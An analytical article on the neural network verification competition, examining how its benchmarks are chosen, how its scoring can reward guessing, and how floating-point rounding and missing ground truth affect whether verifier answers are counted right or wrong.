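Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark new in 2026, bases its difficulty levels on how α,β-CROWN performs. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it from six image classifiers produced by certified training, which aims to make a network's robustness provable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. Kaulen argues that such failures are becoming a bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting networks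 robust in a reasonable time.

He sorted the problems by running time and drew ten for each network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. Unsolved problems therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the full set.

α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the full set but only 63% of the benchmark in the contest, on the same networks. Much of the difference comes from the sampling, although the contest also allowed less time, an average of 360 seconds per instance.

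It's less clear whether this selection method favours α,β-CROWN. Kaulen already knew that it could solve 42 of the 60 instances in 1,000 seconds, and the selection gave no similar assurance for any other tool. But α,β-CROWN was known to fail on the other 18, which gave a rival with different strengths a chance to overtake it. α,β-CROWN still solved the most instances, with 38, followed by Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16.

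### Simplifying applications to fit

Proposers also change the application when verifiers cannot easily handle it. NN4Sys, a benchmark on networks used inside computer systems, includes a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Because this switch was inconvenient for verifiers, the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof that the larger network's prediction error stays bounded does not apply to the tree.

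A benchmark on drone control replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A stability proof then applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error. For an object-detection benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images.

Some simplifications lose less, such as the one in MetaRoom, which tests whether classifiers give the same answer when a camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Its proposers computed the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement and let all the pixels vary independently within those ranges. The resulting set contains every image from the movement, so a proof still covers the whole movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce. Verifiers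 solved 99 of the 100 instances, which is more informative about real camera movements than a similar result on NN4Sys would be about real databases.

### Competitors as proposers

In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks: NN4Sys, ViT, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, the object-detection benchmark, the drone benchmark and SoundnessBench. It proposed one of these with outside collaborators. Members of other competing teams, including several organisers, proposed at least six more. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook, who co-wrote the 2026 report, works on Vibecheck and nnenum and proposed three benchmarks alone or with colleagues. Kaulen, also a co-author, entered the tool SuperSimple and proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark.

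*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, a 2020 conference paper, warns that developers can introduce selection bias when they choose their own problems. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers tend to know best the problems that their methods were designed for, and those may not represent what other users need. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025), whose second author leads the NeuralSAT team, complains that verifier developers supply many of the contest's problems and that the result lacks diversity and challenge.

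There is also a good case for letting competitors propose problems. They know which network operations other tools can read and roughly how hard a problem current tools can solve. The unfiltered traffic-sign benchmark shows what can happen without that knowledge. Competitors' proposals can even hurt their own scores. α,β-CROWN lost points on SoundnessBench, which its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers.

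The 2026 results allow a rough check for bias. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get proportionally fewer. The table shows the top four tools' average scores on the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks and on the remaining 17, calculated from the results Ladner and colleagues report.

| Tool | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | Other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
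| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on all 17 benchmarks that its team did not propose, and missed the highest score only on three of its own. Removing its seven benchmarks would leave the order of the top four unchanged, so its win does not depend on them. However, its average lead over PyRAT is 38 points on those seven, compared with 16 on the other 17. This could reflect a bias towards the team's own methods, or simply that these benchmarks are harder and leave more room for differences.

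### How many problems are still difficult?

SuperSimple, Kaulen's deliberately basic entry, helps show which benchmarks have become too easy. He argues that a benchmark has little value for measuring further progress if a gradient attack followed by simple bounds can solve nearly all of its problems.

More than half of the 1,551 regular instances that SuperSimple settled in 2026 came from the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. It solved 46% of instances overall, but its average falls to 29% if each benchmark counts equally. It also gave 14 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, all on the benchmark of translated logical formulas.

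The malware benchmark is the clearest case of saturation. SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all 150. In the benchmark proposed by the CORA team, by contrast, most instances were either easy or too hard for the leading tools to solve in the time allowed. SuperSimple solved 147 of the 180 and the two best tools solved 152 each, so only about five instances separated a minimal tool from the best.

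SuperSimple can score low even on an easy benchmark. It solved nothing on Collins Aerospace's benchmark on the wear of aircraft parts, where seven other tools solved all 62 instances. α,β-CROWN's results are a better sign of saturation at the top. It solved every instance of 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and 190 of the 209 instances it left unsolved across the track came from five image-classification benchmarks: ViT, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Challenging Certified Training and the CORA team's set. Unless the organisers add harder problems, the regular track has little room outside those five to show further improvement by α,β-CROWN.

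### Making old problems harder

Li and Nguyen's tool, ReluSplitter, makes existing problems harder without changing what the network computes. It replaces stable neurons, which verifiers do not have to split into cases, with unstable ones.

In their example, a ReLU unit's incoming value z always lies between 3 and 7. The unit is therefore always active, and its output is simply z. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and replaces the unit with two new ones whose inputs are z − 4.5 and 4.5 − z. Both inputs can be positive or negative, so both units are unstable. A third unit recombines their outputs:

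ReLU(ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5) = z

The equation holds because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t for every number t, and because z is positive here, so the property has the same answer as before. This also helps catch errors, since a verifier that gives different answers for the two versions must be wrong on one of them.

A verifier that bounds the two new units separately loses precision. With the straight-line limits that CROWN uses, and a slope of 0.375 for the second unit, the upper limit on the recombined value is z + 0.94 instead of z. Splitting into cases removes the error, but the example network has four unstable neurons instead of two, so the number of possible combinations rises from 4 to 16.

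To measure the effect, Li and Nguyen took 350 instances that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes from four older benchmarks. They made a hardened version of each instance, and a control version with the same number of extra units but no added instability. They then compared running times on up to four verifiers.

The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN took on average 12.6 times as long on the hardened versions, but the median instance took only 10% longer and one took about 150 times as long. The control versions took 7% longer on average, so instability caused nearly all of the slowdown. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN did not slow down. On a set of residual networks, its average time rose about sevenfold on the hardened versions and fourfold on the controls, so the extra units alone accounted for much of the increase.

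α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT ran out of time on 55 hardened instances from the two sets of convolutional and residual networks. When Li and Nguyen allowed 20 minutes per instance, only seven became solvable. All four verifiers could solve the 41 original digit problems, but on the hardened versions NeuralSAT ran out of time on none, nnenum on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13.

The 2026 contest included 120 instances from ReluSplitter, some of them unmodified originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, NeuralSAT and ACT (from the University of New South Wales) solved 108 each, and PyRAT solved 94. The benchmark therefore no longer separated the top two verifiers, though it still showed differences in the middle of the field. The added difficulty is also artificial. A verifier could in principle recognise the paired units and merge each pair, which would improve its score on this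 benchmark without making it better at verifying networks that people use.

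## How points are awarded

A short scoring rule combines the tools' thousands of answers into one ranking. Under this rule, some answers earn far more points than others, and a tool can sometimes raise its expected score by guessing.

### From answers to a total

Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. A tool that gives R right and W wrong answers on a benchmark therefore has

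P = 10R − 150W

points. Its score on that benchmark is

S = 100 × P / P_best,

where P_best is the highest number of points that any tool earned there. The total is the sum of S over all benchmarks in the track, so the most a tool could get in 2026 was 2,400 in the regular track and 600 in the extended one. The written rules stop there, but the result tables show one more step: if P is negative, S is zero.

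For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers accept an "unsat" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample.

Dividing by the best tool's points gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. safeNLP, the set of small sentence classifiers, makes up 32% of the regular instances but only 4% of the maximum total. One correct answer added 0.09 points to the total on safeNLP and 8.3 points on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers.

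The effect of a wrong answer on the score varies in the same way. In the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues report, CORA gave one wrong answer on each of these two benchmarks. On safeNLP, the error lowered its score from 90.9 to 89.5. On cersyve, it had 11 right answers and one wrong, for 110 − 150 = −40 points, and it scored zero.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that a tool is about to run out of time and has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. It can answer "unknown" for no points, or guess "unsat". If p is the probability that the guess is wrong and another tool exposes it, the expected gain is

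10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive whenever p is below 10/160, or 6.25%.

The chance that an "unsat" answer is shown to be wrong can be small even when the property may well be false, because someone has to find a counterexample. On the four regular benchmarks where no tool found a counterexample in 2026, every "unsat" earned 10 points, with or without a proof.

The scoring gives the same credit for an "unsat" answer based on sampling as for one based on a proof. SobolBox, which relies on sampling for its "unsat" answers, gave 204 that the organisers accepted in the 2026 regular track, and these supplied about half of its total score of 450.8. Most were on benchmarks where other tools had proved the same properties, so they were probably right.

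Wrong answers can also come from bugs or rounding errors, and the same threshold determines whether a tool ends up with any points. The table shows four tools on safeNLP in 2026. The last column gives the score each tool would have had if it had answered "unknown" whenever it was wrong.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Share wrong | Points | Score | Score without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
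| α,β-CROWN | 1,080 | 0 | 0% | 10,800 | 100 | 100 |
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 6.0% | 310 | 2.9 | 77.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | 8.2% | −3,270 | 0 | 89.2 |
| Agate | 162 | 661 | 80.3% | −97,530 | 0 | 15.0 |

NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 right answers and lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones. It also scored zero on SoundnessBench, where 27 right answers and eight wrong ones left it with −930 points. Without those errors, it would have scored 89.2 and 50.9 on the two benchmarks, for a total of about 1,866. It would then have placed third instead of fourth, ahead of PyRAT, which scored 1,813.6.

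### Losses stop at zero

A tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so wrong answers can lose it at most the points it would otherwise have earned on that benchmark. Agate gave 955 wrong answers across the regular track, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Without the floor at zero, its points would add up to about −141,000, but its total score is zero.

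Because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, the penalty for wrong answers has the least effect where the tool performs worst. A tool that cannot solve any instance of a benchmark would score zero anyway, so guessing on all of them cannot lower its score. A tool that would score well without guessing could lose many more points.

A program that printed "unsat" for every instance without opening the network file would have scored 100 on each of the four 2026 benchmarks without known counterexamples. On the benchmark of simplified aircraft-taxiing controllers, which has one counterexample among 60 instances, it would have had 590 − 150 = 440 points, for a score of 73.3. It would have scored at or near zero on every other benchmark. Its total of about 473 would have beaten SobolBox and fallen just short of nnenum's 489.3. Without the floor, safeNLP alone would have lowered its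 total by about 880. The organisers would presumably disqualify such an entry.

Something similar happened on the safeNLP benchmark in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings that differ in how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. SobolBox gave the same 816 "unsat" answers in both. In the first ranking, 21 of those answers (2.6%) counted as wrong, and SobolBox scored 64.4 on the benchmark. In the second, 403 counted as wrong, and its points on the benchmark fell from 6,950 to −54,170, but its total score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0.

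With a heavier penalty, a tool would need to be more certain before guessing was worthwhile. At −1,000 points per error, a guess would raise its expected score only if p, the chance of being wrong, were below 1%. But a heavier penalty would not affect a tool whose score is already zero, and it would make the ranking depend even more on a few disputed answers.

### Where the 2026 totals came from

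α,β-CROWN's total was 2,344.0 out of 2,400. It scored 100 on 21 benchmarks and lost points on three:

2,100 + 61.5 (ViT) + 83.0 (SoundnessBench) + 99.4 (TinyImageNet) = 2,343.9,

which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

α,β-CROWN lost to Vibecheck on TinyImageNet because it found one fewer counterexample. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN got the remaining one wrong. The penalty for that answer left it with 440 points to Vibecheck's 530. If it had answered "unknown" instead, the normalized scores would have been 100 for α,β-CROWN and 89.8 for Vibecheck.

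α,β-CROWN's largest loss was on the vision transformers. ACT answered "unsat" on all 200 instances, and no tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received 2,000 points, the total against which the other tools were scored. α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties and scored 61.5. ACT's result is surprising because it came tenth overall and proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, little more than a quarter of α,β-CROWN's number. It is unclear from the points whether ACT found a better method for transformers or made errors that nobody exposed, because a program that always prints "unsat" would have earned the same 2,000. If ACT had not entered this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's total would have been about 2,382 with the same answers.

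Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN. More than half of that gap, 38.9 points, came from the traffic-sign benchmark, a set of 45 problems on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Those 14 extra counterexamples therefore contributed more to the winner's margin than any difference in what the two tools could prove.

### What the sum rewards

Most teams can raise their total fastest by entering more benchmarks. A tool that solves half as many instances as the best tool on a new benchmark earns 50 points, while a tool that already has 95 points on an old one can gain only five more. Entering carries almost no risk, because a tool that fails scores zero, the same as if it had not been entered.

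Ranking the tools by instances solved instead of total score leaves the top four in the same order. The differences are in the middle of the table:

| Tool | Total score | Place | Instances solved | Place by instances | Benchmarks with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 5 | 1,991 | 6 | 19 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 6 | 1,776 | 7 | 13 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 7 | 2,048 | 5 | 11 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 8 | 1,677 | 8 | 20 |
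| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 9 | 1,551 | 10 | 15 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 10 | 1,558 | 9 | 10 |

Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units. It entered 11 benchmarks and averaged a score of 91, beating NNV on ten of them and tying on the other. NNV still finished two places higher because it scored another 339 points on eight benchmarks that Bright did not enter.

FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, is even more specialized. It handles only one network design, the two-level lattice, and exploits that design's structure. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, so it avoids the exponential growth that general verifiers face. It could enter only one benchmark, so its total could not exceed 100 points. Müller and colleagues list it ninth of eleven tools in 2022, and it came last of seven in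 2023.

It makes sense to reward breadth, because an engineer with an unfamiliar network needs a tool that can at least read it, and supporting many network operations takes real work that seldom gets credit in research papers. However, a low rank is weak evidence of how good a specialised tool is at its own task.

A tool's score on a benchmark also depends on how other tools perform, and the leading tool can't raise its own score by solving more instances. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of the 60 instances. If it had solved all 60, it would still have scored 100, but the other tools' scores would have fallen, with Vibecheck dropping from 86.8 to 55.

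This dependence can also lower the leader's score. In the first of the two 2025 rankings, NNV scored 100 on CIFAR-100 with 190 "unsat" answers, and α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. In the second, 19 of NNV's answers (10%) counted as wrong, which put its score below zero. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100, though none of its answers had changed.

The scoring formula does not account for how much a result matters outside the contest. A proof about an aircraft's collision-avoidance advice earns the same 10 points as a proof about a translated logic puzzle, and its weight in the total depends only on how many points the best tool collected on that benchmark. Other weights would be hard to agree on, and competitors would have a stake in the choice. Equal weights avoid that dispute, but they let the people who propose and vote on benchmarks decide how much each problem is worth.

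### Earlier penalties and the time bonus

The organisers have changed the rules twice since the first ranked contest. The last column shows the break-even point for an "unsat" guess that earns no time bonus.

| Year | Wrong answer | Counterexample that a simple attack finds | Time bonus | Guessing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −100 | 1 point | yes | 9.1% |
| 2022 | −100 | 10 points | yes | 9.1% |
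| 2023–2026 | −150 | 10 points | no | 6.25% |

With a lighter penalty of −100 per error, NeuralSAT would have kept 1,030 points on safeNLP in 2026 and scored 9.5 instead of zero, and nnenum would have scored 27.9 instead of 2.9.

The time bonus gave two extra points to the fastest tool on each solved instance and one to the second fastest. To keep trivial differences from deciding the bonus, the organisers treated any time under one second as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. They also subtracted each tool's start-up time, measured on tiny networks, because loading the software and reserving a GPU can take five seconds, but a user who checks many properties in one session does this only once. Bak and colleagues found that this correction disadvantaged tools in GPU mode if they started faster on a CPU, and they published a second set of scores to allow for this.

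Dividing each tool's points by the best tool's magnified the two-point bonus for being fastest. If one tool was always fastest, it earned 12 points per instance and scored 100 on the benchmark, while a tool that solved everything in third place scored 83.3. Over 24 benchmarks, that difference would come to 400 points, about six times the gap between first and second in 2026. Teams therefore had good reason to try their quickest method first and to save time on easy instances.

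Brix and colleagues report that the organisers dropped the bonus in 2023. (The remark that "previous years" had a bonus also appears in the 2024 and 2025 reports, which makes the change look more recent.) Since then, speed has affected the score only through the time limit. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, PyRAT took 2.1 seconds and ACT 99.3, and both earned 10 points. Teams can now run a long attack before attempting a proof, or try several methods in turn until the time runs out, without losing points for being slow. This suits anyone who wants as many properties settled as possible, but it hides differences in speed that would matter to someone with thousands of properties to check. Ladner and colleagues still describe the contest's goal as comparing tools on "scalability and speed".

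In 2021, easy counterexamples earned one point each, which favoured proofs much more than today's scoring does. On safeNLP in 2026, SuperSimple scored 76.2, mostly because it found all 662 known counterexamples with a standard gradient attack. If each of those counterexamples had been worth one point, it would have scored about 47.

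## How wrong answers are caught or missed

A verifier can report a counterexample that does not break the property, or it can declare a false property proved. The second error is more dangerous for anyone who relies on a proof to keep an aircraft or a power grid safe. The organisers catch the first error by running the network on the submitted input, but they catch the second only if another tool finds a counterexample.

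Ladner and colleagues require a tool that reports a violation to prove it. A false proof is therefore caught only when a competitor's attack finds a violation, and stronger attacks might reveal more false proofs than the results show. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when the tools share code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, for example, both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA software library, so a bug there could produce the same false answer in both.

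### Unsat answers based on samples

SobolBox, the one-person entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, can answer "unsat" without proving it. It spreads test inputs over the allowed set using a Sobol sequence, a standard method for covering a space with few gaps. It then runs optimisation routines from the inputs with the most extreme outputs to find even more extreme ones. If the resulting range of outputs contains no violation, SobolBox answers "unsat". A proof would need a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, but this range covers only the outputs the tool has seen.

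A small function with one input shows the difference:

g(x) = 100·[ReLU(x − 0.70) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.71) + ReLU(x − 0.72)], for x between −1 and 1

The function g(x) is zero everywhere except between 0.70 and 0.72, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. The claim that g(x) never exceeds 0.6 is false, but testing only points outside the spike would not reveal this. With one input the risk is small, because 1,000 evenly spaced points would put about ten inside the spike. With 30 inputs, testing every combination of just two values per input takes 2^30 points, or about a billion.

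SobolBox's record fits this pattern. In the first of the two 2025 rankings, Kaulen and colleagues credit it with 1,122 unsat answers, behind only α,β-CROWN (1,493) and NeuralSAT (1,382). On the four benchmarks whose networks have two to five inputs, 201 of SobolBox's unsat answers stood and the organisers marked one answer wrong. On safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs, about half of its unsat answers counted as wrong in the second ranking.

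In 2026 SobolBox solved every instance of two benchmarks, one with four inputs and one with two, and other tools confirmed its answers. On the image-generation benchmark, however, the organisers accepted nine unsat answers from SobolBox, one more than from any other tool, so it may have earned points for a property that nobody has proved. It also made two errors there and lost its whole score for that benchmark as a result.

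NNV, too, can answer "unsat" without a full proof, because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. This may explain why it gave unusually many unsat answers on CIFAR-100 in 2025, some of which the second ranking counted as wrong. Both teams describe their methods openly, but the results tables put all accepted unsat answers in one column, whether they are based on a proof or a sample.

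### ACT and the vision transformers

ACT's 200 unsat answers on the vision transformer benchmark (ViT) in 2026 are harder to judge. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, so for up to 77 instances ACT's answer is the only one. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that these answers are correct, because the proposers had already removed the images for which a strong attack could find one.

ACT's other results give mixed evidence. It does not return "unsat" whenever its attack fails, since it left 151 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances open. On the benchmark of translated logical formulas, it found all 50 counterexamples that exist, and its only "unsat" result was correct. Its developers also describe a check that compares computed bounds with the network's actual outputs on sampled inputs to detect errors in the verifier.

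The organisers marked seven of ACT's answers wrong on a benchmark of 72 instances about distribution shift, meaning realistic changes to an image. Those seven are the only instances on which other tools found counterexamples and ACT did not. ACT either claimed to have proved seven false properties or reported violations without submitting valid counterexamples. Its three errors on the ACAS Xu benchmark make the second explanation plausible. ACT found 46 of the 47 counterexamples there, so at most one of those errors can have been a false proof.

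The transformer result remains unsettled because the contest could neither confirm nor refute it, and ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, the benchmark made to expose false proofs. A single valid counterexample would show that at least one of the 200 answers is wrong, while confirming them all would require proofs that someone else can check.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Building problems with known answers is one way around the missing ground truth. SoundnessBench follows a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues, *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, which proposed a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The function g shows one way a gradient attack can miss them. The function is flat outside the spike, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow. Even with 100 random starting points, the attack would miss the spike 37% of the time. A sound verifier may fail to settle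 an instance with a hidden counterexample, but it will never declare the property proved.

In 2025, all 50 instances of SoundnessBench had counterexamples, so every "unsat" answer was wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and answered "unsat" 12 times, while CORA found none and answered "unsat" 18 times. The first of that year's rankings still credited all 30 "unsat" answers, which gave CORA a score of 36 out of 100 on the benchmark.

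The second 2025 ranking, which accepted counterexamples more readily, appears to have corrected this. Between the two rankings, NeuralSAT's error count rose by 12 and CORA's by 18. But the correction depended on another tool's counterexamples rather than the known answers. Kaulen and colleagues wrote that the organisers would explore using known answers as the ground truth, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the plan in the 2026 report.

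The 2025 design was also weak because the proposers announced that every instance had a counterexample, so a team could avoid all errors if its tool never returned "unsat" on that benchmark. The 2026 version has 60 instances and mixes true and false properties. The organisers accepted 14 unsat answers from each of α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA. NeuralSAT made eight errors, α,β-CROWN made one, and no other tool made any.

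The SAT ReLU benchmark, made from translated logical formulas, tests for wrong answers more directly. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, and turned each into a small network. In 2026 the organisers marked as wrong 14 answers from SuperSimple, one from CORA and 42 from Agate, the prototype with the counterexample bug.

These networks also test how carefully a verifier handles rounding. The first output must be at least 1, which means the input satisfies the formula. The second output must be at most zero, but it is positive for every input that contains anything other than zeros and ones. Since a network's output changes continuously, the second output at a satisfying input has to be exactly zero. Even a tiny numerical error can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

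Known answers seem to have improved at least one tool. In 2025 SobolBox gave 10 right answers and 33 wrong ones on SAT ReLU. For 2026 its developer added a separate search for inputs made of zeros and ones. This search never returns "unsat". SobolBox then found 49 of the 50 counterexamples and made no errors.

Both benchmarks cover only part of what verifiers do. The 2026 SoundnessBench networks contain linear layers, convolutions and ReLU units, and the SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer. A verifier could pass both and still mishandle, for example, the softmax function in a transformer.

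### Why replaying a counterexample can fail

Running a network on a submitted input is not always a conclusive test, because computers round. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, so nearly every addition or multiplication introduces a small error, and the order of operations can change the result. For example, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, it rounds the exact sum, −99,999,999, to −100,000,000 because the format cannot store it. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

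A network adds up thousands of products. Different processors and software libraries add them in different orders, so the final scores can differ in their last digits. This seldom matters for ordinary inputs, where one class scores well above the rest. But an attack searching for a counterexample can stop as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes. The two scores may then be almost equal, and a difference in the last digit can reverse their order.

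Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 contest, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. They published one ranking that required an exact violation on replay and another that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. NNV placed fifth in the first ranking, ahead of nnenum by 796.4 to 740.3. The two swapped places in the second, where NNV trailed by 697.3 to 740.8 because it lost its whole score on CIFAR-100.

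A tolerance creates a problem of its own, because it changes the question. The function used earlier to explain branch and bound,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

reaches its maximum of exactly 0.5 at x = 0.5. The claim that f(x) never exceeds 0.5 is therefore true, and a good verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.000001, however, x = 0.5 would pass as a counterexample, because 0.5 is within a millionth of violating the claim. The verifier would lose points for a correct proof.

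Without a tolerance, the 2025 results are contradictory. In the first ranking for safeNLP, SobolBox earned points for 795 unsat answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 1,080 instances, so the two tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 of them. Counterexamples that narrowly failed on replay apparently still earned points for the tool that submitted them but did not count against other tools.

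### The stricter rule of 2026

For 2026, the organisers replaced the two rankings with one rule. They run every submitted input on a processor with fixed software versions, and apply the limits on inputs more strictly than those on outputs.

| Submitted input | Output on replay | Result for the tool | Makes others' "unsat" wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the input limits exactly | Violates the property exactly | 10 points | Yes |
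| Meets the input limits exactly | Within 0.0001 of violating it | 10 points | No |
| Any other counterexample | Any | Penalty | No |

Correct proofs are no longer marked wrong because of a tolerance, and tools do not lose points when their arithmetic differs slightly from the reference. But two tools can still earn points for opposite answers to the same instance, as happened in the extended track. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, 34 as unsat and 16 as sat. PyRAT and Vibecheck each earned points for 17 counterexamples, so on at least one instance α,β-CROWN earned 10 points for "unsat" and another tool earned 10 for "sat".

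Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so its output only approximates the network's exact mathematical output. Fixing the software versions makes the verdict on a borderline counterexample repeatable, but a different version could give a different verdict. The hardware can still vary, because the organisers use the processor of whichever machine each team chose.

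The strict treatment of inputs probably explains most of the errors by established tools in 2026. NeuralSAT made 86 errors on safeNLP that year and none the year before, although both reports list the same version of the program. In 2025 it found 645 of the 647 known counterexamples. In 2026 it was credited with 573 of 662, and adding the 86 errors gives 659, almost the same share. NeuralSAT most likely found these 86 violations but wrote out inputs very slightly outside the permitted range. nnenum's results on the same benchmark, with 54 errors and 579 accepted counterexamples, fit this pattern too.

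If so, these tools were right that the properties fail, and an engineer given their answers would correctly learn that the network is unsafe. A false proof would instead lead the engineer to trust an unsafe network. The contest penalizes both kinds of error equally and reports them in the same column. Of the 180 errors by tools other than Agate in the 2026 regular track, 140 are these safeNLP errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum. The error count is therefore a poor measure of how often verifiers give false proofs, because it includes many badly written counterexamples and leaves out every false proof that nobody exposed.

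### The program that actually runs

Rounding also affects proofs. A verifier rounds in its own calculations, so it may compute an upper limit slightly below the true maximum. It can guard against this by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound under rounding on a CPU. They make no such claim for GPUs, and in 2026 they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

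Secondly, most verifiers reason about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, while the network in use rounds at every step. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the gap with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, this fails just above 15. SoftSign(15) is 15/16, or 0.9375. The next test value is about 15.00000286. Adding 1 to get the denominator should give 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the sum rounds up to about 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large, and the result falls to about 0.93749994. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, which is false for the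 program.

A drop of 0.00000006 is harmless by itself, but Manino and colleagues cite earlier research in which such discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs. An attacker who knows how the program rounds can look for inputs on which its output differs from the ideal network's.

The obvious remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools can do this. They wrote 912 verification problems with known answers as C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which account for rounding and other details of real code. On average, the tools gave the right answer on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and no conclusive answer on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time, and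 supplying code for the mathematical functions they lacked made little difference.

The tools that model rounding cannot yet handle even the small networks that contest verifiers solve routinely, and about one in five of the answers they do give is wrong. But most of the tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released. The yearly software verification competition has used the new version since its 2026 edition.

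It is also hard to say what the right program is. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. A group within the ONNX community is working on a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

### Proofs that another program can check

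A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. It would remove the asymmetry between sat and unsat answers, because both would come with evidence. Take the claim that f(x), the function with a maximum of 0.5, never exceeds 0.6. A certificate could contain two cases:

- If x is at most 0, both ReLU units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
- If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x. Call the second unit's output r. Then r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x − 0.5. Adding these gives 2r ≥ x − 0.5, so f(x) = x − 2r ≤ 0.5.

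To check this, a checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every allowed input, that each inequality holds for a ReLU unit, and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or which inequalities it tried first. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can't cause anyone to accept a false proof, even if the verifier is a huge program full of GPU code. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding in the verifier doesn't matter either.

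A certificate for a larger network has the same parts. It lists the final cases of the branch-and-bound search and, for each case, gives the weights for a sum of the inequalities that rules out a counterexample. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, with Matthew Dwyer, developed a method for producing and checking such certificates in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Other groups have worked on the problem since at least 2022.

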